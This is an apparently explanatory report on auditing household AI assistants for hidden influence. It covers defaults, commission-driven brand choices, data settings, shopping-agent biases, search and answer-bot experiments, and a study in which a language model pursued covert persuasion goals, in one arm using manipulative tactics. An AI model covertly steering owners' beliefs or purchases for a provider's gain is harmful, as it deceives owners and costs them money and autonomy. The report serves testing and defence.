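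The first step in the check is to list every choice the assistant makes without being asked and who gains from each. The gains in this table are possibilities to investigate, not known practices.

| Choice | Who may gain | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Brand | A maker that pays commission, and the provider | Preset a different brand |
| Shop | The provider's own shop or a partner | Preset a rival shop |
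| Delivery | A shop that charges for speed | Preset the slowest free option |
| News source | A publisher with a contract | Preset another publisher |
| Data sharing | The provider, which gets training material | Turn sharing off |
| Memory | The owner, through convenience, and the provider | Turn memory off for a month |
| Renewal | The provider | Let the subscription lapse unless the owner renews it |

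The tester then changes one default, keeps everything else the same, and compares what owners end up with. For coffee, the tester counts what owners keep after any cancellations and returns, not what the assistant proposed. A provider can randomly assign each of thousands of owners one of the two defaults. A single owner can toss a coin before each order to choose the preset brand, and record how often he overrules that choice.

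Adding a third group, in which the assistant has to ask "Which coffee?" and read out the choices, helps separate the effects of the two defaults. In the earlier invented example, 50 owners in 100 bought the more expensive coffee when it was the default, and 30 did when the cheaper one was. If 35 buy it when the assistant asks, 15 points of the 20-point gap come from making the more expensive coffee the default, and the other 5 come from making the cheaper one the default.

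A large gap doesn't prove manipulation, because a default can also give people what they want with less trouble. The tester should tell owners afterwards about the prices and any commission, and ask which coffee they would have picked. If most owners who got the more expensive coffee say they would have picked the cheaper one, the default worked against them.

### Why people keep the default, and what a voice adds

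Changing a default takes effort, since the owner has to notice that there was a choice, find out what else is available and ask for it. Many people also read a default as advice from whoever set it. Once an option is in place, people judge the others against it and dislike giving it up. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) calls these three mechanisms ease, endorsement and endowment.

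Two trained raters scored published experiments for how strongly each design was likely to trigger the mechanisms of endorsement, endowment and ease. Defaults had larger effects in the experiments that scored higher on endorsement or endowment. Scores for ease had no detectable relationship with the size of the effect, which is surprising because people often attribute the effect of defaults to laziness. But the raters judged from the design of each study, without measurements of how long participants hesitated or what they thought, so this is weak evidence against effort as a cause.

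How far people treat a default as an endorsement depends on whether they trust whoever set it. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite an experiment by David Tannenbaum and colleagues in which defaults had less effect on people who distrusted the person or organization that had set them. An owner who learns that the provider earns a commission may start overruling the assistant, which gives the provider a commercial reason not to mention the commission.

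A voice assistant probably strengthens all three mechanisms. A shop's website can show its preselected coffee beside a dozen others with their prices, but a smart speaker usually names one coffee and asks for a yes, because few people would listen to a list of twelve. To compare, the owner has to ask for alternatives and their prices, then remember the answers. A single spoken answer also sounds like a recommendation, and an assistant can call a brand "your usual" after one order. That phrase may itself make the brand more attractive, since Jachimowicz and colleagues cite another experiment in which arbitrarily labelling a policy as the status quo had that effect.

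All this is inferred from how defaults work elsewhere. Jachimowicz and colleagues found no clear difference between experiments presented online and the rest, but they stopped collecting studies in May 2017 and did not separate spoken choices from written ones. The broader averages discussed below don't separate them either. A tester could measure the difference by giving some owners a choice by voice and others the same choice, with the same default, on a phone screen. An owner can do a rougher test in five minutes by asking for coffee, counting the exchanges it takes to hear three alternatives with prices, and noting whether the assistant states the total before it places the order.

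### How strongly defaults affect choices

A meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 results, covering 73,675 people, from experiments that compared an opt-out default (the option applies unless the person refuses it) with an opt-in default (it applies only if the person asks for it). The average effect was a Cohen's *d* of 0.68, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.83, where *d* is the difference between the two groups divided by the typical spread within them. In the experiments with a yes-or-no outcome, people were on average 27 percentage points more likely to end up with an option when it was the default.

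Both groups in these experiments had a default, so the 27-point difference is between two opposite defaults. The difference between a default and an open question would usually be smaller, as in the coffee example with three groups.

The results also varied widely around the average. Of the 58 results, 46 were positive and statistically significant, ten were not significant, and two were significantly negative, meaning that people were less likely to choose an option when it was the default. Effects were larger for consumer purchases and seemed smaller for environmental choices. Jachimowicz and colleagues speculate that people may hold consumer preferences less firmly. If so, a default should affect which brand of kitchen roll an owner buys more than it affects what a vegetarian owner eats for dinner.

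### The dispute over nudges in general

Defaults are one kind of nudge, and researchers disagree sharply about how well nudges work. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) pooled more than 200 studies of reminders, labels, comparisons with neighbours, defaults and other techniques. It reported an average effect size (*d*) of 0.45 (0.43 in the corrected paper), and 0.62 for defaults alone. It also estimated that about 15 per cent of nudges would backfire.

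The problem is publication bias. If researchers run twenty small experiments on a useless nudge, one or two may look impressive by luck. Journals are more likely to publish those, and researchers may not write up the rest, so a meta-analysis of the published results then finds an effect that isn't there. Mertens and colleagues saw signs of this in their collection, where small studies tended to report larger effects. The average effect fell to 0.31 when they assumed moderate bias and to 0.03 when they assumed severe bias. They thought the data only partly supported the severe assumption, and kept their conclusion that nudges work.

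Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the data without relying on a single assumption about publication bias. They combined many statistical models, some estimating how likely different results are to be published and others estimating how effects change with a study's precision. They gave more weight to the models that predicted the data better. The estimated average effect fell from 0.43 to 0.04.

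Maier and colleagues' result for defaults is much less clear than their paper's title suggests. They analysed defaults only as part of a category called "structure", which also includes other changes to how choices are arranged. The average for that category fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.43, and the data fitted an effect about as well as no effect. When they used only the most precise result from each study, the estimate rose to 0.23 and the evidence favoured an effect by about three to one.

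Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026), a blog post, objects to the near-zero average. About 91 per cent of the published estimates are positive. The reanalysis assumes that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve, so an average near zero implies that nearly as many nudges backfire as succeed, and that most of the failures went unpublished. The same data could come from a lopsided distribution in which most nudges have very little effect and a few have a large one, and the models cannot be used to distinguish the two. Replication Index also calculates that, under Maier and colleagues' own model, the nudges with positive effects average 0.26. This figure is less helpful to an owner, because the positive half of any such curve has an average above zero, and nobody knows in advance which half a new nudge belongs to. The point about variation is still sound, and Maier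 and colleagues also say that some nudges might work.

*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) avoided much of the problem by using records of every trial, successful or not, run by two American "nudge units", teams that apply behavioural research to government services. The 126 trials that qualified covered 23 million people. A typical nudge was a reworded letter or email encouraging people to do something such as re-enrol in a savings plan. The nudges raised the share of people who did what was encouraged by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 for nudges in academic journals.

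The size of the experiments explains much of this. According to the 2020 working paper by DellaVigna and Linos, the median group that received a nudge had 484 people in the academic studies and 10,006 in the government trials. A small experiment produces a significant result only if the effect is large or chance makes it look large. In the published version, they attribute about 70 per cent of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges, such as more face-to-face contact in the academic studies.

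DellaVigna and Linos excluded changes of default from both samples in their comparison. The nudge units had tested hardly any, because institutional constraints largely ruled them out, and they note in the working paper that defaults tend to have larger effects. The 1.4-point figure therefore measures the effect of government nudges such as rewritten letters, and can't establish how much a household assistant influences its owner by filling in a brand the owner didn't specify.

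### The figure to expect

The estimates are easier to compare in the coffee example. For yes-or-no choices, Jachimowicz and colleagues calculated *d* with an arcsine formula, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of people in the two groups who take the option:

*d* = 2 arcsin √*p*₁ − 2 arcsin √*p*₂

The table assumes that 30 in 100 owners would buy the more expensive coffee without the influence, and applies each estimate to that baseline. Where a source gives percentage points, the table adds them to the baseline.

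| Estimate | What it covers | Buyers per 100, up from 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Jachimowicz and colleagues, 27 points | Defaults only | 57 |
| Mertens and colleagues, *d* = 0.62 | Defaults only | 60 |
| Maier and colleagues, *d* = 0.12 | Defaults and other "structure" nudges, corrected | 36 (interval 30 to 51) |
| Maier and colleagues, *d* = 0.04 | All nudges, corrected | 32 |
| DellaVigna and Linos, 8.7 points | Academic nudges, no defaults | 39 |
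| DellaVigna and Linos, 1.4 points | Government nudges, no defaults | 31 |

For a purchase the owner has no strong feelings about, an estimate of the assistant's influence should start from about 27 points. That figure comes from experiments on defaults, whereas the two lowest estimates either don't isolate defaults or don't include them. Defaults also had their largest effect on consumer purchases. The figure may well be too high. Jachimowicz and colleagues' check for publication bias suggested that, if anything, large effects were missing, but they advise caution because such tests are less reliable when results vary so much. A correction like Maier and colleagues' might lower the figure considerably, and an effect of 6 points would be no great surprise. A spoken default could have a larger effect than a written one, but there is no good basis for adding a number for that.

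A reminder, or a change in the assistant's wording that leaves the default the same, probably has an effect of 1 or 2 percentage points. Even an effect that small is useful to a provider with a million customers, since 1.4 points is 14,000 customers.

The smaller the expected effect, the more owners a test needs. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 30 to 57 per cent, a tester needs about 50 owners in each group. Detecting a rise to 36 per cent takes about 960 in each, and a rise of 1.4 points takes about 17,000. A provider that tried a default on 100 customers and found no effect has therefore ruled out little besides a large effect.

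Testers should ask for results in percentage points or money, because *d* can mislead. Replication Index traces the largest effect in the nudge data, a *d* of 3.08, to a cafeteria that served bigger portions on some days. Everyone who finished the main dish got the same score, so the scores had very little spread, which inflated *d*. When the outcome was calories in the whole meal, *d* was about 0.80.

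### When the assistant also pays

The experiments on defaults measure how often a person accepts a preset option. If an assistant has permission to buy without confirmation, the owner doesn't have to accept anything. The assistant buys the default every time, and the owner can undo the purchase only if he notices it and sends the item back. The tester then has to examine how the assistant itself chooses from a shop's page.

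This part of the check needs no human volunteers. The tester gives the assistant the same instruction and the same ten coffees many times, changing one thing about the page at a time. Moving a coffee from first place to eighth shows whether position matters. Adding a "sponsored" or "best seller" label to an otherwise identical listing shows the label's effect, and raising the price in small steps shows how much more the assistant will pay before it switches. Each version needs repeating because a language model can answer the same request differently. If an assistant bought a coffee in 16 of 20 runs when it came first and 7 of 20 when it came eighth, the difference would be 45 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 18 to 72. That would be enough to show that position matters, but not precisely how much.

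*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) is an early study of how shopping agents respond to position, labels and price. An owner still needs results for his own assistant, and new results after each update, because a new model may react differently to the same page.

An assistant's preference for the first product listed could be an accident of training, but it still costs the owner money. This is more serious when the provider also sets or sells the order of the products. Tests that place sponsored products first in a chat are a separate matter, because the owner still makes the choice.

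The assistant may also add things nobody asked for. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026), a report for the American civil liberties organisation the Center for Democracy & Technology, lists this as "Sneaky Purchases", in which a service puts items in a basket or on a bill through ticked boxes, hidden defaults or silent extras. According to the report, chatbots do not currently control users' baskets, but the shopping agents that companies are developing blur the line between advice and purchase. For a household assistant that already has a payment card, the check is to compare every item on a month's bills, including delivery upgrades, insurance and trial subscriptions, with the owner's requests.

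### Defaults on data and memory

Joshi and colleagues' report is also the most useful source on the defaults that an owner never hears about. It describes 37 dark patterns, which are designs that get users to do what they would not otherwise choose. Joshi and colleagues collected the patterns from earlier research on websites, games and other technology, kept those that could apply to chatbots, and looked for examples in current products. The list is therefore a good checklist, but it doesn't estimate how common each pattern is or how much it changes what people do.

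Two of the patterns are defaults in the ordinary sense. "Default Sharing" means that the company stores and shares more than users expect unless they intervene. ChatGPT, for example, saves conversations unless the user deletes them or opens a temporary chat. "Bad Defaults" are settings preselected to suit the company. The main example is the setting that lets the company train models on users' conversations, which is often turned on from the start and hard to find.

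Some of these defaults are easy to defend. An assistant that forgot everything overnight couldn't reorder the usual coffee or remember a nut allergy. There is a much stronger case for storing conversations to make the assistant work than for training future models on them, and an owner should be able to allow storage but refuse training. Joshi and colleagues recommend collecting only the data the service needs and leaving training and personalisation off until the user turns them on.

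A few of their examples stretch the idea of a dark pattern. They count it as pressure to overshare when ChatGPT and Claude, asked about furniture, requested the room's dimensions and the budget. A human shop assistant would ask the same questions. It matters more whether the provider keeps the room's dimensions afterwards and what else it uses them for.

Defaults are more troubling when the owner cannot change them or loses something by doing so. Joshi and colleagues report that Meta's smart glasses record voice commands with no general way to opt out, so the wearer has to delete recordings one at a time. They also describe a researcher who turned off ChatGPT's data consent option and lost two years of work when the system deleted his history. Few people would experiment with their privacy settings after a loss like that. A tester should export a copy of everything before changing these settings.

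After saving a copy, the tester can turn off memory and training separately, and note what stops working and whether the assistant gave any warning. A week later he can ask about something the owner mentioned before the change. A correct answer suggests that the assistant still has access to the old record. He should check the settings again after the next software update, in case the update has turned anything back on.

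A provider can test whether a default data setting suits owners in general by asking a random group of new owners to choose, with neither answer preselected and both described in equally plain words. If 80 per cent of owners share their conversations under the default but only 30 per cent agree when asked, the provider can't reasonably treat the difference, 50 per cent of owners, as having consented.

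## Reading the experiments on recommender systems

The experiments on defaults measured what people ended up with. An assistant's recommendations can also affect what its owner sees, how much he says he likes it and what he believes about it. Researchers have been testing recommender systems on these outcomes since long before chatbots were common. Suppose a smart speaker names only one coffee, and the owner buys it, gives it four stars out of five and tells a friend that it is the best value in the shop. He could easily have bought it and given it four stars without believing that it was the best value. An effect on one outcome is therefore weak evidence of an effect on the others.

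### What people say they like

Cosley, Lam and colleagues, in *Is seeing believing?* (2003), asked people to rate films that they had already rated. Some of them saw what was supposedly the system's prediction of their rating. People who saw no prediction mostly repeated their earlier rating. When the researchers showed altered predictions, the new ratings moved towards the number on the screen, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

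Perhaps these people had half forgotten the films and took the prediction as a clue to their own opinion. In two of the three laboratory experiments in *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (Adomavicius and colleagues, 2013), people rated a television programme immediately after watching it, so they were less likely to have forgotten what they thought of it. The predictions still influenced their ratings.

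A higher rating doesn't prove that someone enjoyed something more, since a person who has just seen "4.5" may simply use the scale more generously. A change in what people would pay is harder to explain that way. In *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers’ Willingness to Pay* (2018), members of the same group showed people star ratings for digital songs and asked how much they would pay for each. Participants thought the ratings reflected their own tastes, but the researchers had assigned the ratings at random. Participants could also listen to samples, a better source of information than the stars. Even so, each extra star raised the price they would pay by 10 to 15 per cent, according to the Carlson School, the business school where two of the researchers work.

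Ratings don't always have this effect. In another experiment, star ratings, download counts and recommendations made no difference when people spent real money on songs and could explore them at leisure. When exploring became slightly more cumbersome, sales became less evenly spread across the songs. Comparing products by voice is also cumbersome, so an owner who has to do it may rely more on what the assistant recommends.

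Anchoring also makes a recommender look more accurate than it is. Suppose the assistant predicts that its owner will give a film four stars. He would have given it three on his own, but after hearing the prediction he gives it three and a half. The provider records an error of half a star when the real error was a whole star, and the inflated rating becomes training data for the next prediction. A provider that reports accurate predictions should therefore say whether owners heard them before rating. An owner can avoid the problem by deciding on his score before he hears the prediction.

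### Search rankings and the trouble with percentages

In *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact* (2015), Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson reported a much larger effect of rankings on how people say they would vote. They concluded that biased search rankings can shift undecided voters' preferences by 20 per cent or more. In their first study, Americans read short introductions to two Australian politicians they barely knew and said which they would vote for. They then browsed 30 web pages through a mock search engine and chose again. Everyone could read the same pages, and only the order differed.

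In *Watching the watchers*, the computer scientist Katharina Zweig objects mainly to how Epstein and Robertson measured the effect. Their "vote manipulation power" combines the results for people whose rankings favoured either candidate. In the first experiment, support for candidate A rose from 8 to 22 among the 34 people whose rankings favoured her, and support for candidate B rose from 23 to 24 among the 34 whose rankings favoured him. Votes for the favoured candidate therefore rose from 31 to 46 across the two groups, and this increase of 15 is 48 per cent of the original 31. But only 15 more people out of 68, or 22 per cent, chose the favoured candidate, and 14 of those 15 were in the group whose rankings favoured A.

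In a two-candidate race where voters start evenly divided, the 48 per cent figure equals the winning margin that the bias would produce, because each voter who switches takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other. Zweig is right that it is not the share of voters who can be swayed.

Another reason to combine the two groups is that averaging them cancels out any general drift in opinion. Epstein and Li (2024) inadvertently illustrate this in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, which used the same method on topics other than elections, with people who said they had no strong beliefs about the topic. In the fracking experiment, people who saw balanced results moved 0.73 points against fracking on an 11-point scale. Those who saw anti-fracking pages at the top moved 1.76 points against it, so a good part of that change would probably have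 happened without the bias. The same drift made the pro-fracking rankings look less effective than they were.

The next table gives the reported figures as the number of extra people, per hundred, who chose the favoured side. The calculations for the last three rows start from an assumed even split among participants.

| Experiment | Reported power | Extra people per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Search ranking, two unfamiliar politicians (first experiment) | 48% | 22 |
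| Search ranking, Indian election | 10.6% | 2 to 4, depending on the candidate |
| Search ranking, artificial intelligence | 25.0% | 13 |
| Search ranking, fracking | 30.9% | 15 |
| Search ranking, sexual orientation | 17.8% | 10 |
| One biased answer box above balanced results | 38.6% | 19 |
| One spoken answer | 43.8% | 22 |
| Six spoken answers | 65.8% | 33 |

The Indian experiment is the most realistic of these because it took place just before a real election and its 2,150 participants knew the three candidates. Zweig traces the widely quoted "20 per cent" to this experiment. Epstein and Robertson reached 19.8 per cent by leaving out people who had abandoned the favoured candidate, reasoning that a search engine could learn not to show them biased results. An even more widely quoted figure, 80 per cent, comes from one of many demographic subgroups they examined, and if enough small groups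 are tested, one will show a large effect by chance.

Zweig accepts that ranking has some effect, and other researchers have found it too. Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017), in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, replicated it with 3,600 people in 39 countries. None of this shows that the effect lasts, and Epstein and Li acknowledge that they didn't measure opinions later. They recruited their participants in 2016 from a website for paid online tasks, and acknowledge that these people may not represent the general population.

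### One spoken answer

In *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, Epstein, Lee and colleagues (2022) came closest to testing a household assistant. They built Dyslexa, an imitation of Amazon's Alexa, and recruited 1,138 American voters online. Participants read about 120 words on each of two Australian politicians, said whom they would vote for, and clicked one or more questions from a list of ten. Dyslexa answered each one aloud, and participants then said again whom they would vote for.

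One question was which candidate favoured a stronger relationship with the United States. Dyslexa named one politician and added that his opponent wanted more trade with Russia and China. Other participants heard the same answer with the names swapped. After one such answer, the favoured candidate gained about 22 votes per hundred people. In the corresponding control group, where the answer was equally likely to favour either candidate, the proportions did not change.

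This tests something different from the ranking experiments, which reordered genuine web pages. The two versions of Dyslexa's answer could hardly both be true, so Epstein and colleagues mostly measured the effect of false information. The participants also had very little other information. If an American knows almost nothing about two foreign politicians and hears that one of them wants closer ties with America, he has a reason to prefer that one. His reasoning may be sound even though Dyslexa has deceived him.

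*The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)* (2025), a later experiment from Epstein's group, shows how easily such participants can be swayed. After three rounds of biased answers from a simulated assistant, the vote manipulation power reached 98.6 per cent, which means that if people started evenly divided, nearly all of them finished on the favoured side. No real electorate shifts like that, so calculations that multiply these laboratory effects by millions of voters, as Epstein and colleagues do, probably exaggerate the danger to elections a good deal. They may exaggerate less for a household assistant, because an owner choosing between two unfamiliar water filters often knows as little as Dyslexa's participants did.

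The 2022 experiments also show why testers need to measure the outcomes separately. In one, a biased answer box above balanced search results moved about 19 votes per hundred, but people's ratings of the candidates' likeability and trustworthiness didn't change significantly, so a test that measured only those ratings would have missed the effect on votes.

In one experiment, the search results were already biased, and adding an answer box with the same bias made little further difference to votes. But it reduced the average number of results people clicked from 4.25 to 3.35. A household assistant that gives only one answer may likewise leave its owner with fewer alternatives to compare.

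About 5 per cent of participants reported bias in the assistant after one answer, and 41 per cent did after six answers favouring the same candidate. When one of Dyslexa's answers favoured the other candidate, the proportion after six answers fell to 7 per cent, and the effect on votes was still large. The researchers asked only whether anything "bothered" people, to avoid suggesting bias to them, so these figures leave out anyone who noticed the bias and didn't mind.

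Noticing the bias didn't reliably protect people either. Among people who heard four one-sided answers, those who reported bias moved much less than the rest. After six answers there was no clear difference. In the search experiments, people who noticed the bias moved further in its direction than those who didn't. These comparisons can't establish what effect noticing has, because the people who noticed may have differed from the others to begin with. But they suggest that an owner who can tell when the assistant is pushing something shouldn't assume this keeps him safe.

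### What feeds do to political beliefs

Experiments on social media feeds are a harder test, because they involve people's own accounts and existing opinions. They usually compare a chronological feed, which lists posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first, with an algorithmic one. The algorithmic feed selects and reorders posts, and may add some from accounts the person doesn't follow.

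Around the 2020 American election, Andrew Guess and other academics worked with Meta to move Facebook and Instagram users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one. In 2023 they reported that the change lowered engagement and substantially altered the political content people saw, but had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes. Related studies of posts from like-minded sources and amplified political news on Meta's platforms also found no effect on attitudes.

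Many people took this as evidence that feed algorithms don't affect political opinions. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues point out in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026) that turning an algorithm off can only show what happens to people already exposed to it. In the summer of 2023, without X's involvement, they recruited active American users of the platform, formerly Twitter, and paid them to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Some of the 4,965 people who finished had previously used the algorithmic feed and others the chronological one, so the experiment could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

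Among the roughly 1,200 people who began on the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved opinions in a conservative direction:

| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Switched to algorithmic |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% |
| Considered the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% |
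| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% |

These differences compare everyone by the feed they were assigned, including the minority who didn't stick to it. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations (the standard deviation is the typical spread of people's answers), with an interval from 0.04 to 0.21. The effect is small, but the experiment measured real opinions and didn't require lying to participants about two strangers.

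Switching the algorithm off did not move opinions back. The group that had it switched off was about three times as large, so the result isn't explained by having too few participants. The estimated effect for this group on the same index was 0.02, which is precise enough to make a reversal of 0.12 very unlikely.

The accounts people followed probably explain much of the difference. X's algorithm showed more posts by political activists and more conservative posts than the chronological feed. People who switched it on began to follow more conservative activists. Gauthier and colleagues found that those users' chronological feeds would contain 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who then turned the algorithm off would still get the activists' posts, because he now followed them. This could also explain the result on Facebook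 and Instagram, where people had been using the algorithm before the experiment began.

Another possible explanation is that the users who had chosen the chronological feed, only about a quarter of those on X, differed from the rest in ways the survey didn't capture, such as a stronger wish for control. Adjusting for age, education and similar characteristics changed the results little, but it can't account for unmeasured differences. The effect seemed to come from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to be sure.

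### Why the results seem to conflict

Much of the apparent conflict arises because studies measure different outcomes. Studies of Google's search engine and YouTube's recommendations have found little evidence of "filter bubbles", in which people see mostly material they already agree with. That finding is about what people see, so it doesn't rule out an effect on beliefs, since a varied set of videos can still contain one that changes somebody's mind.

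The results also depend on which beliefs an experiment measures. Switching X's algorithm on had no detectable effect on which party people supported or on affective polarisation, the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one. Party loyalties may be too settled to move in seven weeks, whereas an opinion about a recent criminal investigation is newer and easier to change. The Meta study also found no change in polarisation.

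But length can't be the whole explanation. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which researchers used a browser extension to raise or lower posts in X's algorithmic feed that expressed anti-democratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party. This did influence affective polarisation. The change was narrower than switching from an algorithmic to a chronological feed, which alters the mix of news, entertainment and activism all at once, so some of the effects may cancel each other out.

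People who deactivated Facebook for an experiment in 2018 became less polarised. Deactivation removes the accounts a person follows as well as the algorithm that suggested them, so the result fits the explanation based on followed accounts but doesn't prove it.

All these experiments studied particular platforms at particular times. X's owner can change the algorithm whenever he likes, so the results from 2023 may not apply to the feed users see now.

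### Engagement and what users want

In the X experiment, people who switched the algorithm on used X more, but their satisfaction with life didn't improve. Providers often treat heavier use as a sign that people like what they are getting, and this result gives some reason to doubt that. The evidence is weak because overall life satisfaction is a crude measure of how good a feed is.

Posts in the algorithmic feed had an average of 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. This indicates that the algorithm favours whatever gets a reaction, although the comparison is slightly circular, because posts that the algorithm shows to more people have more chances to collect likes. Among the people who began on the algorithmic feed, 68 per cent said they used X for hard news, yet news organisations supplied only 11 per cent of the posts in that feed, against 27 per cent in the chronological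 one. Entertainment accounts supplied 52 per cent of the posts in the algorithmic feed, up from 42 per cent in the chronological one.

A defender of the algorithm could say that people get their news from journalists and activists as well as from news organisations, or that they claim to want news but really want jokes. Both may be true. A direct test would be to show people posts from each feed without saying which feed they came from, and ask which they would want to see again. Counting how many people leave the algorithm on wouldn't be enough, because the algorithmic feed is X's default, and people may keep a default without preferring it.

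A provider can run the same test on an assistant by asking a random sample of owners which of last week's conversations they were glad to have had, then comparing the answers with how long each conversation lasted. If owners often regret the longest conversations, time spent talking is a poor measure of how well the assistant serves them.

### From a feed to a household assistant

The rating experiments apply fairly directly to household assistants. An assistant that says "You'll love this one" is giving a predicted rating in words, which can raise what the owner is willing to pay even if the prediction is worthless. The results on search and spoken answers probably apply best to choices the owner knows and cares little about. He is more likely to accept the assistant's opinion of dishwasher tablets than its opinion of the political party he has always voted for.

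The X experiment suggests that an assistant's personalised recommendations may keep affecting an owner after they are turned off, because the assistant may already have added favourite shops, subscriptions and news sources that stay in place, much as the followed accounts did on X. A tester who turns off recommendations for existing owners and sees no difference therefore can't conclude that they had no effect. A better test starts with new owners and gives a random half of them recommendations from the first day. With existing owners, the tester should list and remove whatever they saved or subscribed to at the assistant's suggestion before treating the recommendations as off.

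The effect sizes in these experiments don't apply to assistants. A feed ranks posts that other people wrote, while an assistant composes its own answers and can adapt them to each reply, so conversation might persuade people more than a ranking does. But a feed has advantages an assistant lacks, such as hundreds of posts a day and the apparent agreement of thousands of strangers.

Composed answers are also harder to check than feeds. Gauthier and colleagues had participants save the first 100 posts from both their chronological and algorithmic feeds, which let the researchers count what the algorithm added and removed. A conversation has no chronological version to compare it with. The nearest equivalent is to move the commission from one brand to another, as in the coffee example, and compare the transcripts. Spoken answers are lost unless someone records them, so an owner who wants to check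 them later needs an assistant that keeps a log he can read.

Unlike a recommender feed, an assistant with permission to spend can order things by itself, so a tester who only asks owners for their opinions would miss any change in what the assistant buys.

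## Testing whether conversation changes the owner's beliefs and decisions

A conversational assistant can answer its owner's objections, which a default or a ranked list can't. If the owner says coffee B is too expensive, the assistant can reply that a bag of B lasts longer, or that he deserves a treat. To find out whether the conversation influences him, a tester has to know what he thought beforehand, what he would have thought without it, and whether he acts on any new opinion.

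### A protocol to copy

The Google DeepMind study by Akbulut and colleagues is a good template for such a test because it measures beliefs and actions and counts the tactics the AI used. The researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, on 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Each person went through five steps on one subject (public policy, finance or health).

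1. Belief before. People gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy experiment, this was how far they supported a proposal, such as replacing India's farm subsidies with a yearly cash payment. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum, $1,000 for the Americans, between a steady fund and a risky one. In health, they said how strongly they preferred one of two supplements, of which one worked faster but carried more risk of side effects.
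2. Conversation or cards. Two randomly chosen groups chatted with the model for at least five exchanges. The control group turned over cards that made a case for one side.
3. Belief after, on the same scale.
4. A commitment in principle, such as signing a petition or asking to speak to a financial or health adviser.
5. A commitment with money. In the policy experiment, Americans could donate part of a $3 bonus to a campaign group that shared their final view. In finance, they could keep an extra $1 or stake it on the split they had chosen, with a chance of doubling it or losing half. In health, people could give up some of their bonus for a few days' supply of the supplement.

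The charities, funds and supplements were all invented, and the researchers explained this to everyone afterwards.

Both versions of the model had a covert goal, such as getting the person to oppose the policy. The researchers told one version to pursue its goal with specific manipulative tactics. They suggested no tactics to the other version and told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation.

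People who already leaned towards the side being argued counted as "strengthened" if they moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80. People who leaned the other way counted as "flipped" if they crossed the midpoint.

### What the conversations changed

The percentages in the next table come from the study's counts. The figures in brackets are odds ratios relative to the cards, and a dagger marks those whose 95 per cent confidence interval includes 1.

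| Outcome | Cards | Covert goal only | Told to use manipulative tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened, policy | 47% | 55% (1.39) | 56% (1.46) |
| Strengthened, finance | 17% | 42% (3.53) | 49% (4.76) |
| Strengthened, health | 58% | 50% (0.73) | 59% (1.04†) |
| Flipped, policy | 31% | 46% (1.83) | 49% (2.10) |
| Flipped, finance | 35% | 62% (3.05) | 65% (3.44) |
| Flipped, health | 46% | 41% (0.79†) | 55% (1.42) |
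| Committed money, policy | 12% | 15% (1.25†) | 15% (1.25†) |
| Committed money, finance | 52% | 60% (1.38) | 62% (1.52) |
| Committed money, health | 10% | 10% (1.02†) | 11% (1.16†) |

Conversation changed people's beliefs much more than their donations. In the policy experiment, the conversations reversed the views of 14 to 18 more people per hundred than the cards did, but only two or three more per hundred donated. The study was too small to rule out an effect on donations, because reliably testing for such a small difference would take about 2,800 people in each group and it had about 1,200. Conversation raised the share who signed a petition from 34 per cent to about 40 per cent. In finance and health, it had no clear effect on whether people made the commitment in principle.

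The financial stake is the clearest sign that conversation changed what people did with money, but it is hard to interpret. People staked the dollar on whichever split they had chosen, so doing so may show confidence in that choice rather than obedience to the model.

Results also differed by country. India differed significantly from the United Kingdom or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. Indian participants were more likely to commit themselves on policy and health, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. A provider that has tested its assistant only on Americans therefore knows little about how it affects users in India.

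### The health result and the strength of the cards

On health topics, when the model had only a covert goal, people who talked to it were less likely to strengthen their belief than people who read the cards. The odds ratio was 0.73 (interval 0.58 to 0.93), so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. This result does not show that people resist an AI's advice about their health.

The cards were much more persuasive in health than in the other subjects. They strengthened the beliefs of 58 per cent of people in health, against 17 per cent in finance. The health cards looked like comments from a focus group, such as one from a user who was "out cold in 15 minutes", while the finance cards gave analysts' views. After talking to the model that used manipulative tactics, 56 per cent of people strengthened their beliefs in policy, 49 per cent in finance and 59 per cent in health. These figures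 are fairly close, so much of the difference between the odds ratios of 4.76 in finance and 1.04 in health comes from the cards.

In conversations about health, people who talked to the version with only a covert goal also found it repetitive and rated its knowledge at 2.8 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.1 in finance and 4.3 in policy. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that safety training on medical topics made the model stick closely to the information in its instructions.

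The cards on all three subjects were one-sided, so the odds ratios measure what a conversation adds to one-sided reading, but not the effect of the reading itself. A household test needs a second control group that gets either balanced information or no information.

### Why more manipulative cues did not bring more influence

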